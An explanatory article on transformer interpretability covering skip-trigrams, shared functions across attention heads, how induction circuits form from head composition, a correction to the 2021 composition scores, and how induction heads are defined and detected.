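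The exclusive-or model partly supports both of them. Its weights determine its output after "CCQ", which never occurs in the data. The two heads cancel, and T and F get 50% each, an answer that no list of observed strings would contain. But head 1's high score for B is there to switch the head off, and this only becomes clear from knowing which letters occur together. Olah himself notes that calling "keep … in bay" a bug requires knowledge of real text, since nothing in the weights sets it apart from other skip-trigrams. He suggests first deriving a general account from the weights and then working out what it implies for a particular kind of text.

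### How closely trained models fit the description

A model that could learn an exclusive-or might still behave almost like a set of skip-trigrams after training on ordinary text. Participants in REMIX, a research programme at Redwood, investigated whether this happens. Shlegeris reports only that the description fits "somewhat but not excellently", with no figure for how much prediction loss it leaves unexplained. This is weak evidence, and the description could need only a minor correction or leave a large gap. He also said he had seen no persuasive evidence either way on whether the approximation is useful in practice.

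A small trained model seems at first to be clearer evidence against the approximation. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trains one-layer models on texts such as "John Mary Mary", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. A model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50%, while a model with two heads got every answer right. The paper cites Shlegeris and treats it as established that skip-grams can't perform the task.

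That is only true of rules that ignore position. A rule that uses position can give a name +1 for appearing in either of the first two places and −1 for appearing in the third. After "John Mary Mary", John scores 1 and Mary scores 0. After "John Mary John", Mary scores 1 and John scores 0. The trained heads work in a roughly similar way. One raises both names' scores, and the other mostly separates the right name from the wrong one. When the researcher trained the model without position information, its accuracy fell to about 70%. So the model's success doesn't show that it does anything beyond position-dependent skip-trigrams.

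*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gives the practical reading some direct support. It examines a single-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The model's MLP is bilinear, meaning that it multiplies linear functions of its input together, which makes it easier to analyse. In a search for skip-trigrams ending in a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one head paired a speech verb, such as "say", "shout" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon. The resulting skip-trigrams, such as "whisper … , “", are recognisable patterns in stories. But the result covers one head and one kind of out token, and it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour these weights explain.

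*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) compares the predictions of a full transformer with 160 million parameters to those of n-gram rules. In contexts where five training runs produced similar predictions, some n-gram rule approximated them well. But the researchers chose the best-fitting rule for each context, so the result doesn't show how to predict which rule the model will follow. It does suggest that simple statistics can describe many of a model's predictions, even if they describe the model as a whole poorly.

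### Functions shared between heads

The exclusive-or solution is also hard to understand by studying one head at a time, because neither head solves the task by itself. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) raised a similar possibility, "attention head superposition", in which a model could store more attention patterns and their effects than it has heads. This is analogous to ordinary superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature to a combination of neurons.

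The researchers trained small one-layer models on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams were more common than chance. These skip-trigrams, which they called "OV-incoherent", had the same source token but different destination and out tokens, like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the trained models spread each one over at least two heads.

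Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how a simpler model with two heads did this. One head always attends to the current token and raises the out token as if the source had appeared. The other attends to the source if it is present and writes nothing. If the source is absent, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output. Applied to the "keep" example, with invented numbers and full attention, this gives:

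| Text | Adding head | Cancelling head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | "mind" +6 | 0 | "mind" +6 |
| "keep … at" | "bay" +6 | 0 | "bay" +6 |
| "in", without "keep" | "mind" +6 | "mind" −6 | 0 |
| "at", without "keep" | "bay" +6 | "bay" −6 | 0 |

Two heads can store many such skip-trigrams this way without error. The tables show two opposite rules for "in" and a high attention score for "keep", but they don't show "keep … in mind" as a skip-trigram because "keep" has no OV effect. In practice, each trained head was the adding head for some skip-trigrams and the cancelling head for others.

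The adding head depends only on the current token, so in a language model the direct path could replace it, leaving one head to do the cancelling. This avoids the "keep … in bay" bug, but if "bear" also drew attention away from the current token, to allow "bear … in mind", it would allow "bear … at bay" too.

The model had learned an exact algorithm for the whole set of skip-trigrams. Anthropic's researchers missed it at first because they were looking for one skip-trigram at a time, and they assumed that the model was fitting too many skip-trigrams into too few heads. They concluded that superposition might not be the best name for what the model was doing.

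Greenspan and Wynroe built a toy model for the opposite difficulty, where the destination token stays fixed but the answer depends on two earlier tokens. Each of those tokens is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and every unordered pair has its own answer. The model's two heads each learned a strict order of priority. One attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other used the order 1, 4, 3, 2.

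Suppose the pair is 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which implies that there is no 2, so it raises the answers for (3, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 1). The second attends to 4, which rules out 1, so it raises the answers for (4, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 2). Both heads raise only the answer for the pair of 3 and 4. The competition for attention provides information, because a head that attends to one token shows that no token it prefers more is present. A single head can also solve this task if its vectors have at least four dimensions, so a shortage of heads doesn't fully explain the arrangement.

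The closest parallel to superposition in neurons is an experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which trained a model to compress five predefined attention functions, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, into two heads. The functions settled into a regular geometric arrangement, much as features do in toy models of neurons, but only when the OV circuits were sparse, meaning that most of their entries were zero. The model was given the five attention patterns and learned only how to mix them. The experiment therefore shows that two heads' worth of patterns can hold more than two functions, but it doesn't test whether heads could produce those patterns through a softmax.

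### Replacing heads with smaller units

If real models share functions between heads, researchers need to study some unit other than the head. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacements for the attention layers of two language models. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads in each layer, with only 64 active at each token. Each unit can write in only one direction of the residual stream.

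Some of the resulting units are easy to describe. One is active for "public static" in Java code, and another promotes the words "Four" and "Five". A third performs induction specifically for "you" and draws almost equally on two of the original heads that perform induction more generally. He and colleagues found that about 25% of the units were spread over several heads. This is evidence that heads share functions in a real language model, though most units belonged mainly to one head. The percentage describes the replacement layers, so a different training method might give a different figure.

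The replacement is less successful at explaining where heads attend. Groups of 64 units in Pythia share the same query and key weights, and performance dropped sharply when the researchers gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions. They suspect that some attention patterns need many dimensions, since an induction head, for instance, has to recognise many different previous tokens. Most of the units also remained inactive. Each replacement covers only one layer, so it can't find a function that several layers share.

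Such functions seem to exist. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder jointly on the value vectors from layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model. It needed roughly half as many active features as separate autoencoders for each layer to reach the same error. This suggests that the two layers carry overlapping information, but the researchers chose them because they contained the clearest induction heads, so other pairs might overlap less.

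Jermyn and colleagues think the main remaining problem is explaining why models attend where they do. They tried to break attention scores down into pairs of simple features, one for the query and one for the key. About 1,000 features related to induction provided nearly all the benefit, and adding more barely helped. Some were quite specific, such as features for induction on surnames or on words for directions. But the method didn't reproduce the original attention patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active features, and the team moved on to features with more dimensions.

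*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a method that needs no replacement layer. The method splits a head's attention into contributions along the singular vectors of its own weights, which are paired directions for queries and keys. In a toy model, a few directions accounted for the attention only when the features the head had learned to detect were present. In Pythia, attention generally came to depend on fewer directions during training. The Pythia heads came from a circuit that earlier researchers had identified, so they may be easier to explain than most.

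## How two attention heads combine into an induction circuit

Two-layer models allow composition because the second layer reads a residual stream that already includes the first layer's output. Elhage and colleagues point out that without composition, the second layer would only provide more heads for skip-trigrams. In their small two-layer models, composition seemed to serve mainly to build induction heads.

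### Three kinds of composition

A head reads the residual stream through its query, key and value matrices, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways.

- In Q-composition, the later head's query includes something an earlier head wrote at the destination.
- In K-composition, its keys include something an earlier head wrote at the source positions.
- In V-composition, its values include something an earlier head wrote at the source positions.

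Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it moves. Two heads joined by V-composition act like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two patterns, A^h2 A^h1, and its OV matrix is W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head moves information from two tokens back. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced to a product like this, because the earlier head's output passes through the later head's softmax.

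Exercises that accompany the 2021 paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread show how little capacity a virtual head can use. Two previous-token heads can each carry four numbers. The first copies four from the preceding token. The second copies three others from that token, plus one that the first head had already brought there from one token further back. Together they use seven eighths of their capacity to look one token back and one eighth to look two tokens back, so no head has to specialise in looking two tokens back.

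### The four steps of the circuit

In the text "A B C A", an induction head at the last A should attend to B, because B followed the first A. But B's embedding only identifies B, so a key computed from it alone contains no information about the token before B. The induction circuit adds this information in the first layer.

1. At every position, a previous-token head attends to the token one place back and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at B now holds both "this is B" and "A came before".
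2. The induction head's key at B reads the second of these, the identity of the predecessor.
3. The induction head's query at the last A reads the current token's own identity. It matches the key at B, so the head attends to B.
4. The induction head's OV circuit reads B's own identity and raises the logit of B.

The induction head's key and value read different information from the same position. This works because the previous-token head writes to directions of the residual stream that the token's own embedding mostly doesn't use. The previous-token head does this at every position, whether or not the token recurs. If the current token hasn't appeared earlier in the text, the induction head attends to a special token at the start and adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

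A copying head in a one-layer model relies on a learned table of which tokens tend to follow which. An induction head only has to check whether two tokens are the same, so it can continue a sequence that never occurred in training.

### The matching term in the attention scores

The path expansion from the one-layer model also works for attention scores. Let t_j be the vector that selects the token at position j from the vocabulary (a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere). After the first layer, the residual stream at j is

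x_j = W_E t_j + Σ_h Σ_k A^h_jk W_OV^h W_E t_k

Apart from a constant scaling, a second-layer head's score for destination i and source j is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. In a model with twelve heads per layer, x_i and x_j are each a sum of 13 parts, the token's embedding and the outputs of the twelve first-layer heads, so multiplying out gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One term compares the two tokens directly, as in a one-layer model. Twelve involve a first-layer head on the query side only, twelve on the key side only, and the other 144 have one on each side.

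Elhage and colleagues write each term as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. The first factor describes how an earlier head moved the query's information between positions, and the second does the same for the key. The third is a table that turns the two pieces of information into a score. The induction term is

Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W, with W = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E

The identity Id means that the query uses the token at the current position. A^prev is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, so the key uses information from one position before the source. W has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Reading its formula from right to left, we embed the token before the source, pass it through the previous-token head's OV matrix, and compare the result with the embedding of the current token.

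If the previous-token head puts all its attention one position back, the whole term reduces to a single table entry:

score(i, j) = W(t_i, t_(j−1))

For an induction head, W should have large positive entries where the row and column stand for the same token. Elhage and colleagues call such a matrix the QK version of a copying matrix. A source token then gets a high score if the token before it matches the current token, whatever the source token is.

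### The circuit built by hand

The circuit for a vocabulary of A, B and C can be built with a residual stream of nine numbers. The first three hold the token's own identity, with A as (1, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0) and C as (0, 0, 1). The next three hold the previous token's identity, and the last three hold the prediction. The unembedding reads only the last three, so the direct path contributes nothing.

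The previous-token head copies the "own" numbers of the preceding token into the "predecessor" numbers of the current one. The induction head's QK matrix gives a score of 5 if the query's own token equals the key's predecessor, and 0 otherwise. Its OV matrix multiplies the attended token's "own" numbers by 6 and adds them to the prediction. At the last position of "A B C A", this gives:

| Position | Own token | Predecessor | Score | Exponential | Attention |
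|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 148.4 | 98.0% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |

The attention on B is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) = 148.4 / 151.4, or about 0.98. The head therefore adds 0.98 × 6 = 5.88 to the logit of B. It adds 0.08 to A, from two positions, and 0.04 to C. After the final softmax, B has a probability of 99.4%.

The table assumes that the previous-token head writes nothing at position 1. A real head can't do this, because its attention weights have to sum to one and the only token available there is A itself. The head would record A as its own predecessor, position 1 would also score 5, and the induction head would split its attention almost equally between A and B. A start token in front of the text solves the problem by giving the first A a proper predecessor. B then gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or 97.4%, of the attention.

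A match score of 5 would also be too low for a long text. If 2,047 other tokens each score 0, B gets only 6.8% of the attention. With a match score of 10, B gets 91.5%.

Trained previous-token heads are less exact. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, the previous-token head attends mainly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the token two back. Suppose such a head splits its attention 80%, 10% and 10% among these tokens. In the example with a start token, B's score falls to 4, while the scores of C and both A's rise to 0.5 because their "predecessor" numbers now include a small contribution from A. The attention on B falls to about 90%, still enough for a confident prediction.

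The toy also has a separate number for each token, while a head in the 2021 models has only 64 numbers to represent any of 50,000 tokens, so the tokens' vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. If their directions were random, the cosine between two of them would typically be about 1/8 in size. When a matching token scored 10, tokens that don't match would then score around ±1.25. In the text of 2,048 tokens, this would lower the attention on B from 91.5% to roughly 83%.

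*How Do Induction Heads Actually Work in Transformers With Finite Capacity?* examines this compression through two hypotheses about how the circuit could work for any A and B. Both require surprisingly efficient compression, and in quick experiments on a two-layer transformer, neither explained the model's behaviour on induction sequences well. The four steps therefore seem to be an idealisation even for very small models. They also describe only the minimal circuit, as *Some Common Confusion About Induction Heads* stresses, and some trained heads match on more than one preceding token.

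### A second design that passes on a position

The circuit can also find the earlier A first and then move one position forward. The exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread call this "pointer arithmetic" because the model uses the position as an address and adds one to it.

In "A B C A", the earlier head is now a duplicate-token head. At the last A, it attends to the matching token at position 1 and copies the vector encoding that position into the current residual stream. The induction head builds its query from this vector, so the two heads combine through Q-composition. The induction head's QK matrix rotates the vector one position forward, just as a previous-token head's rotates it one position back, so the attention score is highest at position 2. The head attends to B and copies it as before.

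One complication is that the last A also matches itself perfectly. In the exercise, each query and key in the duplicate-token head has eight numbers. Four are used to match tokens, and the other four lower each position's attention score for itself.

| | K-composition design | Q-composition design |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | Previous-token head | Duplicate-token head |
| Where it writes | At B | At the second A |
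| What it writes | The identity of A | The position of the first A |
| What the induction head compares | The current token with each token's predecessor | The position after the first A with each position |

The Q-composition design needs position vectors in the residual stream, because the duplicate-token head has to copy one through its value matrix. The 2021 models have none, so they can't use this design directly. The same is true of models with rotary attention, a popular method that encodes position by rotating the queries and keys. GPT-2 adds position vectors to its token embeddings, so it can use either design.

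Whether GPT-2 uses the second design is less clear. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, credit earlier research with finding both designs in two-layer attention-only models. They are interested in Q-composition because it resembles a model of human memory in which recalling a word brings back the context in which a person studied it, and this context prompts the next word. They identified several induction heads in GPT-2 small by checking where heads attended on repeated random tokens and whether they copied, but a head of either design would pass this test.

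An experiment could distinguish the two designs by removing the earlier heads' output at a single position. Removing it at B would break only the K-composition design, and removing it at the second A would break only the other design.

### Why one ordinary layer is not enough

In a single layer, the attention score between the last A and the B depends only on those two tokens and their positions, so it would be the same if a different token had come before B. Attending to the first A doesn't help either, because the OV circuit's output would then depend only on A. A layer would not have this limit if its keys already included information about the preceding token, but an ordinary layer's keys don't.

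This argument considers one head and one source at a time. As the exclusive-or example showed, several heads together can compute things that such arguments miss. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, therefore prove a limit that covers any number of heads. In their version of the task, the model has to output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. They measure a transformer's size as the product of its number of heads h, its embedding dimension m and its bits of numerical precision p. For a one-layer transformer to solve the task on texts of length n,

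h · m · p = Ω(n)

So the size has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text, even if the vocabulary has only three symbols.

The proof uses a game in which Alice has a string of k bits and Bob has a number i from 1 to k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob has to name her ith bit. Alice doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message must contain at least k bits of information.

They can turn the game into a text by alternating Bob's markers with Alice's bits and adding a question mark at the end. Bob's markers are all 0, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second one, the text is

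0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The token that followed the earlier question mark is 0, so a transformer that solves the induction task gives Bob the right answer.

At the final question mark, each head computes a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights. Both sums split into a part from Alice's bits and a part from Bob's markers. In a one-layer transformer, a token's key and value don't depend on its neighbours, so Alice can compute her part without seeing the markers. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her values, which is m numbers, and the logarithm of her total weight. If she rounds each number to a fixed multiple of p bits, the message has C · h · m · p bits for some constant C. Bob adds his part and finishes the computation. The message must contain at least k bits, and the text has n = 2k + 1 tokens, so h · m · p is at least (n − 1) / (2C).

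With two layers, this strategy fails because the first layer has already combined each bit with the marker before it, so Alice can't compute her contribution to the second layer alone. Sanford and colleagues note that some two-layer transformers solve the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only with the logarithm of n, provided that the vocabulary is no larger than n. This is why they describe the one-layer size as exponentially larger. These constructions have to favour the latest match, which the hand-built circuit above doesn't do. If A had occurred several times, that circuit would divide its attention among the tokens right after each occurrence.

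The theorem sets a minimum size for one-layer transformers that do induction, but the minimum is too low to rule out induction in the one-layer models of 2021. For a context of 2,048 tokens, the product of heads, dimensions and bits of precision (h · m · p) must be at least 1,024/C, where C is larger than one because of rounding in the proof. Twelve heads and 768 dimensions already give 9,216 before counting precision. So the theorem shows that one layer is an inefficient way to do induction as texts get longer, but it doesn't explain why a particular small model lacks an induction head.

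Sanford and colleagues report that Bietti and colleagues (2023) found it difficult to train one-layer transformers to solve the task on one kind of generated data, while two-layer transformers could learn it. This suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to find a one-layer solution, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

The same kind of argument applies to other tasks, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) mentions a similar limit for recognising correctly nested brackets. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) argues that two layers are also enough for induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens. An earlier construction with one head per layer used three layers.

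### Measuring composition, and an error in the 2021 diagram

To find out which heads compose in a trained model, Elhage and colleagues used a score for each pair of heads h1 and h2 in successive layers. For K-composition, it is

‖W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖ · ‖W_OV^h1‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is large if h2's keys read from the directions h1 writes to, and the denominator removes the effect of the matrices' overall size. The Q-composition score uses the transpose of W_QK^h2 instead of W_QK^h2, and the V-composition score uses W_OV^h2.

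In the hand-built circuit, the K-composition score is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The Q- and V-composition scores are zero because the induction head's query and value read only the "own" numbers, and the previous-token head never writes to those.

Two unrelated matrices also overlap somewhat by chance. For random directions in d dimensions, the score is about 1/√d, which is 0.33 in the nine-dimensional toy and 0.036 in a model with 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score for random matrices of the same shapes. Even perfectly aligned heads can have low scores. If two heads share all 64 of their directions and use them equally, the score is 1/√64, or 0.125. It reaches 1 only if each matrix uses a single direction and the two directions match. *Formalizing Composition* tries to define the strength of composition from the subspaces that heads read and write, but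 concludes that its first attempt was too coarse for real systems.

In the 2021 diagram of these scores, the two-layer model's only significant composition was K-composition between a single previous-token head in the first layer and several induction heads in the second. Most other heads seemed not to compose, so Elhage and colleagues regarded them as roughly a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

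But the diagram was wrong, because the software changed the order of the factors to multiply large low-rank matrices efficiently. Reordering is valid for computing eigenvalues, as in the test for copying heads, but not for computing the Frobenius norm. For example, let A be the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Both AB and BA have only zero eigenvalues, but AB is the zero matrix, with norm 0, while BA equals A, with norm 1.

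For K-composition, the score should have used the norm of W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V, where the first two matrices belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. The software instead moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other, giving, for example, W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O. The norm of this product also depends on whether the later head's query and the earlier head's value read the same directions. In an induction circuit they should, because both read a token's own identity. The faulty score therefore picked out induction circuits very clearly and filtered out other kinds of composition.

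Chris Olah published a correction with a new diagram. The K-composition between the previous-token head and the induction heads is as important as before, but the model contains more composition than the original diagram showed. Mainly, two of the induction heads also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Olah notes that this fits the original paper's remark that induction heads often use more than the minimal circuit. However, it weakens the claim that this model used only the minimal one.

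Even a correct composition score measures only how strongly one head reads from another. A later head that used the predecessor's identity to avoid matches could get the same score as one that used it to seek them. Elhage and colleagues therefore also calculated the eigenvalues of the matching table W. For every induction head, they were overwhelmingly positive, as were those of its OV circuit. The researchers had first noticed these heads because of their high K-composition, but selecting heads by that score would not make their eigenvalues positive. The bug doesn't undermine this argument, because the faulty score was also a norm and didn't depend on sign either.

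The evidence on V-composition doesn't depend on the score. Elhage and colleagues ran the model with frozen attention patterns. In the first run, they saved each head's output but kept it out of the residual stream, which left only the direct path. In the second, they inserted the saved outputs, which the heads had computed from token embeddings alone. There was only a small difference in loss between the second run and the full model, and this difference comes from the virtual attention heads. Among the individual heads, the most important to understand seemed to be those in the second layer, where the induction heads are.

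## What counts as an induction head and how one is found

Researchers use the name "induction head" in two ways. Elhage and colleagues describe a mechanism: the head's keys carry information from one token back, its QK circuit matches that information against the current token, and its OV circuit copies the attended token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, instead define the head by two properties that it shows on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

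- Prefix matching: after "A B … A", the head attends to B.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of B.

The behavioural definition does not specify how the head finds B. Its published wording is also misleading. As worded, the head attends to earlier tokens that "were followed by" the current one, which in "A B … A" would be whatever came before the first A. The paper's change log shows that a correction in September 2022 introduced this mistake. The intended meaning, given in the paper's next sentence, is that the head attends to the token that should come next if the pattern repeats.

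### Why the 2022 paper defined the heads by behaviour

Olsson and colleagues admit that the 2021 paper was vague about the definition. It used "induction heads" for heads with a group of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. The 2022 paper covers 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. MLPs make it much harder to trace a mechanism through the weights, but a behavioural test only requires running the model. Tom Lieberum applied the same criterion to the public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

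The narrow definition also keeps the paper's main claim testable. Olsson and colleagues wanted to show that induction heads provide much of a model's in-context learning. If they had defined the heads by their contribution to in-context learning, the claim would have been true by definition.

*Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses fire to illustrate the difference between the two kinds of definition. People who wrongly believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston could still recognise fire by its heat and glow. A behavioural definition is easy to check and doesn't depend on having the right theory. But a correct mechanistic definition predicts more, including how a head will respond to unfamiliar text and what removing it will do.

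### The repeated-random-token test

TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a guide to Neel Nanda's software library for interpretability research, runs the test on GPT-2 small.

1. Draw 50 random tokens and write the sequence out twice, for a total of 100 tokens.
2. Run the model and record the attention pattern of every head.
3. For each head, average the attention that tokens in the second copy pay to the token 49 positions back.
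4. Average the result over ten different sequences.

The distance is 49 because the earlier occurrence of the current token is 50 positions back, and the head should attend to the token after it. For example, the token at position 60 first appeared at position 10, so the head should attend to position 11.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the score as a formula for a sequence of N tokens, where A_ij is the attention from position i to position j:

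score = 1/(N − 1) · Σ A_(i, i−N+1), summed from i = N + 1 to i = 2N − 1

That paper uses N = 1,000. The sum leaves out the last token, which first occurred at the end of the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1. With N = 50, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens scores about 0.014.

A model's prediction loss on a repeated sequence of tokens shows whether it is doing any induction. In GPT-2 small, the loss is very high during the first copy and falls sharply at the halfway point, when the tokens begin to repeat.

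Details vary between studies. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 tokens four times, leave out the most and least common tokens, and put a start token in front. They warn that without the start token, some heads that do prefix matching on real text would get unusually low scores.

### Why the tokens are random

In ordinary text, an induction head and a plain copying head can have the same attention pattern for different reasons. Suppose an article mentions "Barack Obama" twice. At the second "Barack", an induction head attends to the earlier "Obama" because "Barack" came before it. A plain copying head may attend to the same "Obama" because the two words often go together in the training text.

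Random tokens remove this ambiguity. The model hasn't learned to expect any particular random token to follow another, so it can predict the repeated tokens only from the first copy. A few random pairs may be common in real text, but they have little effect on an average over many positions and sequences. Elhage and colleagues consider this probably the hardest test for an induction head. The heads in their two-layer model passed it on a random sequence repeated three times.

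### Measuring copying and choosing a cut-off

For the copying score, Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens without repetition. They multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its direct effect on each logit, subtract the mean, and set negative values to zero so that only increases count. They compare the increase for the attended token with the increases for all the tokens in the sample. The final score ranges from −1, if the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to +1, if it raises only the logit of the attended token.

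Other researchers measure copying differently. Ji-An and colleagues use the eigenvalue ratio introduced above for copying heads, which depends only on the weights. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the attended token's logit with those of 512 random tokens absent from the sequence. It expresses the difference in standard deviations, so a head doesn't score higher just because its output is large.

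Both scores form a continuum, although Olsson and colleagues found a clear group of heads far above chance. A yes-or-no classification therefore needs a cut-off. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* counts a head as an induction head only if it exceeds the 95th percentile on both scores. The paper uses this test to check whether the heads it links to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's tendency to agree with users' opinions are just induction heads, and finds that they are not.

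A percentile only ranks heads against others in the same model, so it is reasonable for comparing those heads but can't show that one model has more induction heads than another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 heads, so about 51 exceed the 95th percentile on each score, however well they do induction. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both tests by chance.

### Checking the definitions against the weights

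Elhage and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in the weights of their two-layer model. They calculated the eigenvalue ratio for each head's OV circuit and for its matching table W, which compares the current token with the token before the source. On a plot of the two ratios, every induction head was in the extreme corner where both are high.

Olsson and colleagues made broader comparisons in their small attention-only models, including heads they had not selected for strong composition. They measured how closely each earlier head followed the previous-token pattern, then added the corresponding W matrices together, weighted by these measurements. The trace of the resulting matrix, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, correlated well with the prefix-matching score. The copying score also correlated well with the OV eigenvalue ratio.

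But the trace detects only one mechanism, so it would miss a head that uses the pointer-arithmetic design, even if that head passes the behavioural test. Olsson and colleagues say they have seen evidence of this design in GPT-2. *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI* counts both designs as mechanistic induction heads. *Some Common Confusion About Induction Heads*, a follow-up by Alexandre Variengien, reserves the term for the two-head mechanism with a previous-token head. Nanda's glossary uses "induction head" for the behaviour and "induction circuit" for the mechanism.

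### Borderline cases

The table shows how some idealised heads would score in the test with two copies of 50 tokens.

| Head | Where it attends in the second copy | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 49 positions back | 1 | High |
| Right attention, no copying | 49 positions back | 1 | Low |
| Fixed distance of 49 | 49 positions back | 1 | High or low |
| Duplicate-token head | 50 positions back | 0 | High or low |
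| Plain copying head | Wherever learned word statistics suggest | Near 0 | High |

A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier A rather than to B, the token after it, so even if it copies, it raises the logit of the wrong token. It may still belong to an induction circuit, since the pointer-arithmetic design uses a duplicate-token head as its earlier head. A plain copying head fails only the attention criterion. Induction heads are the subset of copying heads that also have a high prefix-matching score.

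If the fixed-distance head also copies, it passes both parts of the test without comparing tokens, so it is a false positive. Changing the length of the sequence would expose it, because with 60 tokens the correct distance is 59. The new length has to be chosen carefully, because in the version with 25 tokens and four copies, a distance of 49 is also correct for the third and fourth copies, where the token 50 positions back is the same as the current one. A head with a fixed distance of one, such as a previous-token head, scores close to zero in all versions.

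Heads that attend correctly but copy weakly exist in real models. Olsson and colleagues give the scores of three heads from their 13-billion-parameter model:

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Olsson and colleagues count all three heads as induction heads. The translation head scores higher than the literal copier on prefix matching, but has by far the lowest copying score of the three. On a text in English, French and German, it attends to the word to be translated next, but doesn't always directly raise the logit of the right translation. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further. The copying score ignores such indirect effects, so a low score doesn't show that the head's output is irrelevant to the prediction.

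Translation also fits awkwardly with a definition based on single tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) points out that a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens, and that it is unclear how a head that copies one token at a time would handle this.

Some heads do induction only part of the time. *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI* cites a head in a four-layer attention-only model that completes Python documentation. The head acts as an induction head in one part of the circuit and as an approximate previous-token head in another. A head's role can also change during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that many induction heads later become function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, but that none change in the other direction. A test on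 the finished model would therefore miss some heads that did induction earlier in training.

Two heads with perfect scores can still behave differently on other text. With only two copies of the sequence, each token in the second copy normally has one earlier occurrence, so an induction head has only one token to attend to. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, tested the induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B on text where several tokens had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The heads differed in which of these tokens they attended to, and this also depended on the context.

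### Whether induction heads do one thing

Switching between the two definitions can mislead readers. Variengien describes how writers introduce induction heads as the two-head circuit from the 2021 paper, then say that these heads may explain most in-context learning in large models. The second claim is about heads that researchers identified by behaviour. Readers may conclude that the mechanism of those heads is also known, but a score on random tokens doesn't show how a head works.

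Variengien also doubts that the test captures a head's main function. He suspects that some heads process natural text in complicated ways and fall back on induction only when random tokens leave nothing else to use. In GPT-2 small, four heads from a circuit that works out which person a sentence refers to are in the top 10% on both scores. The test gives them the same label, although two copy the right name to the output and the other two provide information that helps later heads choose it.

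The test can also miss heads that depend heavily on context. Participants in Redwood's REMIX programme replaced the distant part of a single head's input with text from an unrelated document, then measured how much the model's loss increased. Some heads in GPT-2 small were sensitive to this change but had low induction scores. Variengien says it is unclear what these heads do. They could be doing a kind of induction that works only on natural text, or something else.

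Chris Olah is more confident that induction heads form a real category. In the discussion of Shlegeris's counterexample, a critic suggested that the 2021 mechanism described only what induction heads do on some inputs, since Redwood's experiments had found that they also do other things. Olah replied that most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, though some may have additional functions. He based this mainly on looking at their behaviour on many random examples of text, and he acknowledged that this wasn't rigorous.

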